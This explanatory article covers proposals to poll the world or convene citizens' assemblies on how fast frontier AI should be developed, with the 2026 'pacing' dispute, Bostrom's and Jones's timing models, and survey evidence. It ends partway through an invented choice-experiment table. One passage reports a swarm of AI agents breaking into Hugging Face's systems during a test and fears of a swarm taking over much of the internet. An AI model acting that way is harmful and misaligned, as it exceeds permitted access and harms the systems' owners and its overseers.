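# Asking the world's population how fast AI should be developed: global polls and citizens' assemblies on safety, delay and speed

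## Who sets the pace of AI development, and the idea of asking the world

Company executives and heads of government now decide how fast to develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A global poll or citizens' assembly would put that decision to a representative sample of humanity. Slower development may give researchers more time to make the systems safe, but it also delays any benefits, such as new medicines. In 2026 companies and governments quarrelled openly over the pace, and a few writers proposed asking the people it will affect.

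Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies can afford to build them. The best known are American: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. In the news of 2026, the word can also mean AI in general, because President Trump and his officials use it that way, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) points out. A "superintelligence dialogue" between two governments may therefore concern systems already on sale.

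Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI gains capabilities, short of a permanent ban. The term covers a wide range of policies, so people who tell a pollster they favour "pacing" could have very different ones in mind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei, 2026). *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group, offers four options, and the first is a stronger measure, a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce the pause would be to make companies use all their computing power to run existing models.

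Each AI company decides what to train, how much computing power to use and when to release a model, while watching its rivals. The pace of the field results from these decisions, and no one is in charge of setting it. Governments sometimes intervene. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Both steps restricted access to finished models but left companies largely free to decide how fast to build the next ones.

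### The dispute of 2026

The companies had already said that the decision was not theirs alone. In early June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a way to slow or temporarily pause development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI wrote the same week that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that democratic governments must determine the rules.

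On 28 July employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers were worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Researchers call the resulting loop recursive self-improvement. The letter asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signers did not ask for a stop or a pause, and they argued that no single company or country can slow down alone. A company that does so loses ground to the others and barely changes the speed of the whole field.

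In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei published his essay, in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

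Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei also rejected the 2023 calls for a pause, arguing that models were then too weak for researchers to have done much with the extra time. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

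Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and matched the pledge on evaluators. Musk replied "Dario is right", which does not commit him to any policy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were less enthusiastic. Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and the White House adviser David Sacks told the companies that they were free to slow down on their own, according to press reports collected by the citizens' movement Eumans in an opinion piece for Eunews. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered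 the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which interpreted the proposal as an attempt to exclude China from governing AI. Amodei's essay gave some support to that interpretation because, by Eumans' account, it limited the democratic companies' slowdown to what America's lead over China allowed.

Washington and Beijing kept talking, and in late September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected it to cover ways of testing models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. None of these measures limits how fast AI is developed. Trump told the summit of Pacific economies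 in the same city, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports both this statement and Xi's call for international cooperation and open-source AI, which concerns wider access more than pace.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his proposal into five principles for legislation. The most concrete would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic itself put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began a trial wait of 14 days after training each new model.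 Amodei still called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Critics thought Amodei's plan fell well short. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until Congress regulates it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who said nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". By December, positions in American politics ranged from no limits at all to a permanent ban on the most powerful systems.

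### Speaking for the world

Nearly everyone in this dispute invokes people beyond their own constituency. Anthropic wants "the world" to have an option. The employees wrote that "society at large may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was bringing prosperity to "people all around the globe". But executives and employees wrote the proposals, and heads of government refused them, without involving the people they invoked.

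The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered more than 50,000 signatures on an open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety. The signatures are evidence that many people care strongly, but open letters can't measure what share of humanity agrees, because signers choose themselves and nobody counts those who read the text and decline.

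Elected governments have a better claim to set the pace, and OpenAI's position in June relied on that claim. But only Americans vote for an American president, they vote on many matters at once, and frontier AI will also affect people in other countries. China's leaders do not face competitive elections. Trust is also a problem within the United States. Rose (2026) writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that nearly eight in ten Americans consider it urgent that the government pursue AI regulation, but few agree on who should do what, and confidence in both the federal government and technology executives has collapsed. The political scientist Dave Karpf distrusts the companies because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive proposed rules for the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be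 permitted to police itself.

The idea of asking everyone is older than the dispute. In May 2023 Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus told the US Congress that a government agency should regulate AI. A month later, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) remarked that neither man had mentioned the billions of people whom AI would affect. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, Andrew Sorota was a researcher at the philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang was then Taiwan's digital minister. They could cite Altman in support, because he had earlier called a worldwide deliberation on AI governance his "dream scenario". They proposed a global assembly of randomly selected citizens, ideally commissioned by the United Nations, and local assemblies to write policy for particular countries.

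Their evidence was that every component had worked somewhere. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had documented close to 600 deliberations among randomly selected people over twenty years. Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion had led to successful referendums. A pilot for a global climate assembly had met online in 2021. These cases support the claim that ordinary people can deliberate usefully, and the climate pilot suggests they can do so across borders. But no case involved a decision that two rival powers and several very rich companies had reasons to resist.

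In 2023 the three authors wanted the assembly to settle the boundaries of AI and a universal bill of rights, but they did not mention speed. Three years later, eleven days after Amodei's essay, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the companies and national governments, partly so that rivals could trust its findings about one another. Eumans, writing about Europe that same month, wanted public deliberation to shape the rules from the beginning, not just "fill the time a company manages to buy". Amodei had himself written that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slowing frontier development would leave more time for public deliberation.

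### Ways of asking

"Asking the world" can mean several quite different procedures. Take one question and put it through each of them: *Should governments make AI companies improve their most capable systems more slowly than the companies could, even if new medicines and other benefits then arrive later?*

In an opinion poll, a polling firm draws a sample of the population, often about a thousand adults in a country, and each person answers immediately and alone. The firm then reports the percentages who said yes, no and don't know. These answers are raw opinion, meaning people give them without preparation. Polls are meant to count everyone equally, so a farmer who has never used a chatbot counts as much as an engineer who builds them. But the farmer may have first heard the question ten seconds earlier, and she may not know that anyone disputes whether the medicines would really come later.

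A deliberative poll also begins by putting the question to a random sample. The participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss the matter in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the question again in private, without being asked to agree as a group. These second answers are called considered judgements, meaning the opinions people hold after balanced information and discussion. If 60 per cent said yes at the start and 50 per cent say yes at the end, the organisers report both figures, and the ten-point drop is part of the finding.

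A citizens' assembly typically brings together a few dozen to a few hundred people, who learn and deliberate over several days or months and then write common recommendations. Organisers choose the members by lottery (sortition), usually with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and region so that the group resembles the population. Members need not accept the question as it stands. They might recommend slowing only those systems that do AI research, exempting medical tools and reviewing the rule after two years, an answer they couldn't give in a yes-or-no poll. But an assembly's recommendations are harder to compare with other groups' answers, and a vote of 70 to 30 among a hundred members is a rougher measure of public opinion than the same split in a large poll.

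A referendum puts the question to every eligible voter, and how much voters learn about it depends on the campaigns and their own curiosity. The result is binding where the law makes it so, whereas polls and assemblies only advise unless an authority has promised to follow them. Ireland first used an assembly, in which a small group worked out a proposal, and then a referendum, in which the whole electorate decided on it. There is no global equivalent of a referendum, because the world has no electoral roll and no authority that could call a vote and enforce the result.

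Anyone who finds the link can join an open online consultation. Taiwan's government has used the platform Pol.is, which applies machine learning to large numbers of responses to find points that otherwise opposed groups agree on. Landemore and colleagues wrote that digital participation in Taiwan had involved half of the country's 23.5 million people across hundreds of issues. Tang was the responsible minister, so the figure comes from an interested party, but even a much smaller turnout would be large. On the question about AI, such a platform might bring up arguments and compromises that no organiser had thought of. It could not measure what share of the population holds them, and neither could 50,000 signatures, because in both cases people choose whether to take part.

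The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe ran both kinds of exercise in 2021 and 2022. Its multilingual website drew five million visitors, and four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens met to deliberate. If the subject had been the pace of AI, the panels would have given a better indication than the website of what Europeans in general would conclude after thinking it over.

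## What is traded when AI development is slowed or sped up

To judge whether extra safety is worth delaying AI's benefits, people need to know how much safer AI would become, how long the delay would last and who would go without which benefits in the meantime. People who agree on the answers can still disagree about the choice, because some care only about people now alive and others also care about people who may never be born.

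### The terms of the choice

The catastrophe probability (P), often called p(doom) in the field, is the chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. There are no past catastrophes to calculate it from, so every figure is somebody's judgement. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), median expert forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. The same paper cites data on more than 2,700 researchers, 38 to 51 per cent of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. A worked example by the AI Futures Project puts P at 75 per cent if companies develop AI at full speed.

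Delay is useful only if P falls in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on the size of the step and not on its speed. A company that takes the same steps more slowly therefore faces the same danger from the steps and more danger from the extra months, unless researchers use the time to find better protection.

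No one knows how much a month of safety research reduces the risk from AI. In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk. The company can cut this to 8 per cent by first putting all its computing power into safety research and then developing AI along the original path. Its customers would get nothing for two years, losing 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. But Gan took the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the 8 per cent depends on safety research being productive enough. If it is much less productive than assumed, achieving the same protection could take years longer.

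The largest possible harm from delay is loss of life. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Unlike a catastrophe, which would strike everyone at once, delay mainly harms the people who die before new medicine arrives.

### Launch now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate when superintelligence should be built. He takes a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes only by their effects on particular people, in this case those now alive. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

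His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch goes wrong, everybody dies immediately. Launching then increases life expectancy whenever

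(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40.

The two sides are equal when P is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If P is lower, life expectancy for people now alive is higher if superintelligence is launched than if it never is.

This result depends mostly on the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, people would have 60 years left with it and 40 without it, and the break-even P would be 33 per cent. The model also compares only launching now with never launching, and leaves out the option of waiting. In American politics, that choice is relevant mainly to those who want a permanent ban, such as Casar and Sanders, because most supporters of pacing want to launch later.

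### The price of a year's delay

Suppose, as a simplification, that a successful superintelligence would immediately end natural death for everyone and a failed one would kill everyone. About 62 million people, 0.75 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion, die each year. If the probability of failure, P, is 10 per cent, launching today would give each of them a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so waiting a year would lose about 56 million expected lives. Each percentage point by which waiting lowers P would save about 83 million, so a year's delay has to lower P by about 0.7 percentage points to break even.

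Delay therefore saves lives only while P falls by more than 0.75% × (1 − P) a year. When P is 10 per cent, the required fall is 0.675 percentage points, so a fall to 9 per cent would justify a year's wait but a fall to 9.5 per cent would not. The required fall changes little as P gets smaller, so it becomes a larger share of the remaining risk. At a P of 1 per cent, a year of research would have to eliminate about three-quarters of that risk.

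Bostrom's timing model follows the same logic, with 1,400 years of life in place of an end to natural death. He assumes that P shrinks by a constant fraction each year. With m₀ as the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ as the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r as the continuous rate at which P shrinks, the best time to launch is when P has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If P is already lower than that, people now alive do best with an immediate launch. His formula gives these waits, in years:

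| P today | P shrinks by 1% of itself a year | by 5% | by 20% | by 50% | by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| *P below which to launch* | *69%* | *32%* | *10%* | *3%* | *1%* |

The best wait is longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress. Very fast research soon removes most of the danger, and when research is very slow, people die waiting for little extra safety. The bottom row shows the risk that remains at the best launch time. If P falls by 5 per cent of its current value each year, people now alive maximise their expected lifespans by launching while there is still almost a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

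That figure is probably too high even on Bostrom's own terms. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die every year, more than three times the real share of 0.75 per cent. Most people now alive have a low risk of dying this year and a much higher one when they are old, so fewer people would die during a short wait than his model implies. With the real death rate, under the rule in the illustration, the launch would come when P is about 13 per cent instead of 32. The death rate of the people now alive would rise as they aged, so for a wait of a few decades, P at launch would be between those two figures.

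### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds several features of how people value their lives. Their effects are clearest when P starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its current value each year, a case for which the basic formula gives a wait of 8.8 years.

People may care less about years in the far future. If each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before, centuries of extra life lose most of their value, but the danger of dying soon matters almost as much as before, so the best wait grows to about 15 years.

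Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, people would have more reason to hurry, and the wait would shrink to just under six years. But however good life became, an immediate launch would be best only if P were below about 52 per cent, because a much better life would also make it more important to survive to enjoy it.

Finally, the thousandth year of life may be worth less to someone than the fiftieth. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining lifespan doubles or they die immediately. Bostrom takes a measure of this reluctance from health economics. By that measure, a 50 per cent chance of twice the lifespan is worth only about 84 per cent of the lifespan people already have. When this is added to the discounting and the better life, the wait rises back to about nine years and P at launch is 31 per cent, about the same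 as in the basic model.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far, P has fallen at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks that safety research will go much faster once researchers have the system they are worried about, because they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help. Until then, they have only weaker systems and theories to work with. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

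If that is right, a year's pause just before deployment improves safety more than a year's delay now. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years once the system exists. In some, it is even worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the one where safety work is productive sooner. He describes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the capability quickly and deploy it cautiously. He also shows that a rule that responds to evidence is better than a fixed date, because developers can launch early if safety tests go well and keep working if they go badly.

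The advice depends on a clear gap between building a powerful system and using it. But a system can do AI research inside a company before anyone outside has used it, as "Pacing the Frontier" warns. The July break-in at Hugging Face also happened during a test. If the danger begins while a system is still being developed, some of the slowing has to happen during development.

Bostrom does not think every pause would help. A badly designed pause could push development into less careful countries or military programmes. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. In either case the risk, P, might rise during the delay, and people would bear the harms of waiting without becoming safer.

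### People who may never be born

On the impersonal view, what matters is the total value of the future, including the lives of people who may never be born. Extinction would end the lives of the 8.3 billion people alive today and also prevent all later ones. A delay loses much less, since a good future that starts a year later is still almost as long.

Bostrom took this view in earlier work. In his essay *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of the new paper, recalls Bostrom's 2013 calculation that lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in 100 million was worth at least 100 million lives. By that measure, a reduction of that size would more than offset the 56 million expected lives lost to a year's delay in the illustration. On the person-affecting view, the reduction has to be 675,000 times larger to offset the same loss.

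Waiting also carries a risk on the impersonal view, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation before superintelligence arrived to help prevent it. The illustration can include this by replacing the death rate with the yearly risk of such a disaster. If that risk is 0.1 per cent (an invented figure) and P is 10 per cent, delay is worthwhile as long as P falls by more than 0.09 points a year. If P is falling by 0.3 points a year, someone who counts only the living should want to launch now and someone who counts future people should want to wait, so two people who agree on every fact can still give a pollster opposite answers.

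### Economic growth against extinction

Besides lengthening lives, AI could raise incomes. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for higher incomes. In his first model, AI raises income by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent risk of ending humanity. In this model, society should keep using AI until the lives at risk are worth more than another year of growth.

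The answer depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra income loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Jones finds that society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. At a risk aversion of 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, when incomes have risen by 57 per cent and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not use the AI at all at either level of risk aversion.

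The reason is how much people would pay to stay alive. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times an average American's yearly consumption. This multiple increases as people get richer, slowly if their risk aversion is 1 but in step with income if it is 2, in which case they soon have too much to lose.

In a second model the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

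| Risk aversion | Income grows 10% a year | Same growth, and death rates halve | Unlimited income | Unlimited income, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For more cautious people, even unlimited wealth hardly justifies a gamble on AI, but better health does. Extra income makes little difference to people who are already comfortable, whereas a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of dying. A person who expects AI to bring mainly cheaper goods should therefore accept much less risk than one who expects it to cure cancer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents another economic model with a similar pattern, in which almost no risk of extinction is tolerable at a risk aversion of 1.5 or 2, but much more is tolerable at 1 or below.

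Jones also counts future generations. If society gives them nearly full weight and AI does not improve health, the acceptable risk falls towards zero. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because all future generations would enjoy longer lives. Jones compares using AI with never using it, so this result is consistent with the impersonal case for delay. If a later and safer AI could bring the same long lives, future generations would have little to gain from taking the risk now. Jones writes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

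### Objections

Bostrom's and Jones's basic models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, or 830 million people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. But if 830 million people died, the survivors could raise children and rebuild. After an extinction, nobody would be left to do so. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two cases are different and that this could justify accepting less risk. The intuition can also weigh against caution. Some people would find it worse to sacrifice 830 million people for certain than to let everyone share a risk, because the survivors would profit from the deaths of the others. A respondent who is told only her own chance of dying is therefore missing information that matters to her.

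People also care about their children. Bostrom answers that this concern works in both directions, because a grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they want to hurry for hers. That is a fair reply about living relatives, but it does not address the wish for there to be grandchildren at all in a hundred years, or for music, languages and religions to survive.

Even a modest wish to benefit future generations makes a large difference in Bostrom's model. If P starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year, the best launch date for people now alive is 8.8 years away, when P is 32 per cent. They would then live an average of 774 more years. If they would give up a tenth of those years for future generations, they could wait almost 22 years, and P would fall to about 16 per cent. The person-affecting calculation is therefore a poor guide to what living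 people want, unless they are indifferent to future generations.

Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences. He suspects that most people, if asked whether they would accept a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life, would think the question mad. Surveys could test whether he is right. He also complains that Bostrom can disown the reckless conclusions by saying they reflect only one perspective among several. Bostrom does say that his analysis supports no particular policy, and he left the impersonal view for later work. But readers are more likely to remember the phrase "swift to harbor" than these qualifications.

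Häggström's last objection is about consent, which Bostrom never mentions. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement before anyone builds superintelligence would be too much, but he wants the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". A supporter of speed could reply that a delay also imposes deaths on people who have not agreed to it. The two cases are not quite equal, because nobody causes the old age that kills people during a delay, while a company that launches a dangerous system creates a new threat. But the reply shows that a poll or assembly should ask for consent to waiting as well as to launching.

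Medicine may improve without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which other research is about to slow age-related decline by 90 per cent. Most people now alive could then expect to live for another 50 years, and waiting that long would carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does today. A respondent who believes narrower AI tools will soon cure the main diseases of old age has good reason to favour delay, even if she cares only about people now alive.

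### Who gains from speed and who from delay

Old and seriously ill people gain from speed, while the young can wait for better odds, and an average doesn't show this difference. In the illustration, a person with a 10 per cent chance of dying this year should want to wait only if P, now at 10 per cent, falls by more than 9 points during the year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, with a 0.07 per cent chance of dying, benefits from waiting if P falls by more than 0.063 points.

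The poor may also gain from speed. They have less to lose and more to gain, and Jones expects people on low incomes to be more willing to gamble for a much higher standard of living. Bostrom adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many people think it should, the best launch date is earlier.

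But this assumes that the benefits reach everybody. Bostrom's calculations give the average person 1,400 years of life and leave aside the possibility that citizens of the leading countries would benefit more. A farmer in Malawi might reasonably prefer to wait if she expects the new treatments to reach her decades after they reach California, because she would share the risk of a hasty launch immediately but the benefits only much later.

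Some people also feel that a person who has reached 70 has had a full life, so early deaths matter more and the young have the stronger claim. Bostrom doubts this, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them were willing to give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health, so they evidently did not think their lives were already complete.

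### What a respondent must be told

A question that states the exchange fairly might read: *If companies launch superintelligence now, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will kill everyone. If they wait a year, the chance will be 9 per cent. If it works, it will prevent nearly all deaths from disease and old age, in every country. About 62 million people will die during the year. Should the companies wait?*

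Every number in that question is disputable, so pollsters should give different respondents different versions. Some might hear that the risk falls only to 9.8 per cent, or that the treatments will take 20 years to reach poor countries. Respondents also need to know whether the delay comes before or after the system is built, whether rival companies and countries will wait too, and what researchers will do with the time. Otherwise, some will imagine a worldwide safety programme and others a year in which China catches up.

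The answers would reveal something about people's values. A respondent who would wait for a fall to 9 per cent, but not for a fall to 9.8 per cent, is giving roughly the answer that saves the most people alive today. One who would wait even for a fall to 9.99 per cent may care about future generations or may simply doubt the medical benefits, so the pollster has to ask which.

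## What opinion polls measure about speed and safety

Pollsters usually ask about attitudes ("Are you worried about AI?") or policies ("Should development slow down?"). They seldom ask about trade-offs, such as how many years of delay people would accept for a given gain in safety, or how much risk they would accept for a stated benefit. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, last updated in January 2024) lists 45 high-quality American surveys and describes their subject as beliefs, attitudes and policy responses.

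People's attitudes to AI are a poor guide to how fast they want it developed. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey of 3,543 adults in October 2025. Of these, 65 per cent held the view in the title, up eight points in two years, and 25 per cent saw a risk of human extinction within 20 years. Some of the 65 per cent may still want AI quickly because they think the problems are worth it. People who worry little about AI may also support a pause. When the research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, but 51 per cent supported a pause on some AI research, so at least 23 per cent must have held both positions.

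People's answers about AI policy depend on which AI they have in mind. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, conducted long before ChatGPT was released. It found that 41 per cent supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it. When the question was about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, 31 per cent supported development and 27 per cent opposed it.

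### Support for slowing down

The most detailed American poll on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the open letter for a moratorium. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

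The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64 per cent into 30 who said never and 34 who would allow it once its safety is confirmed. Both groups oppose developing it now, but only the first clearly supports a permanent ban.

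The 34 per cent did not say how long they would wait or what they would count as proof. Some may have imagined a year of tests and others half a century, and they may disagree about whether a 1 per cent chance of extinction is safe enough. The answers show that few Americans want the fastest possible development, but not what the others would give up to avoid it.

The poll also found that 58 per cent of respondents considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 22 per cent considered it a bad one. Bostrom's calculations treat 1,400 years of life as a large gain for everybody, but pollsters who use such a benefit in a trade-off question should first ask whether respondents want it. More respondents, 83 per cent, considered curing diseases a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals.

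The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs Global Dialogues, an international survey. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds held in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, whom CIP describes as a representative sample of the globe. Participants answer set questions online, explain their views in their own words, and can agree with one another's explanations. The questions quoted by CIP's research director, Zarinah Agnew, each had just over 1,000 respondents, an average of about 15 per country. That is enough for a rough figure for the whole group but far too few for national figures.

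The year's findings cover trust, emotional support, companionship, children and work, but not how fast companies should develop AI. In the closest results, 53 per cent expected AI to improve their community's well-being, 23 per cent expected it to do harm, and 55 per cent thought it would make good jobs harder to find. Someone who expects AI to improve well-being but make good jobs harder to find could reasonably want it developed faster or more slowly. CIP could put a trade-off question to the same participants, and their explanations would help show how they understood it.

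### How a choice experiment works

In a choice experiment, people choose between packages and researchers work out from many such choices how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. This is one of the pairs:

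| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose would be to strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| The rules would come from | government authorities | technology firms |
| They would apply at the | national level | international level |

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12.5 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. A single choice can't show why a respondent picked a proposal, because she may care about safety, trust governments more than firms or want her own country to decide. But a computer assembled the proposals at random, so those aimed at safety came from governments as often as from firms, and were national as often as international. These other features balance out over some 128,000 pairs, so the 12.5-point difference must be due to the aim.

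In the same comparison, governments lead firms by 2.9 points, and international rules lead national ones by the same margin. Adding up the three effects suggests that people should choose a proposal like the first in the table about 56 per cent of the time against a random rival, and one like the second about 44 per cent. A safety proposal with the less popular features, firms and national rules, would win 53 per cent of the time, and an innovation proposal with governments and international rules would win 47 per cent, so the two popular features together do not make up for the less popular aim.

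The results differ greatly between countries:

| | Lead of safety over innovation (points) | Lead of international over national rules (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | −4.0 |

In China and India, safety's lead is small enough that it could be due to chance, although it is statistically significant without the weights Lundgren and Tallberg use to correct for the panels' shortage of less educated people. The average lead of 12.5 points gives about 2,000 Germans the same influence as about 2,000 Indians. Weighting countries by population would shrink it to about 5 points, so a global poll that counted every person equally would probably show a weaker preference for safety than most of the national polls. International rules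 were also least popular in the two countries that build most frontier AI, and pacing would achieve little without those two countries.

The experiment shows only which of two appealing aims people favour when they aren't told how much risk each proposal would remove or how long people would wait for new medicines. "Innovation" also doesn't necessarily mean faster development.

The same method could find the price. In this invented pair, the features are amounts:

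| | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives in | 2 years | 5 years |
| Chance that it kills everyone | 6% | 4% |
| New medicines reach poor countries | 5 years later | 15 years later |

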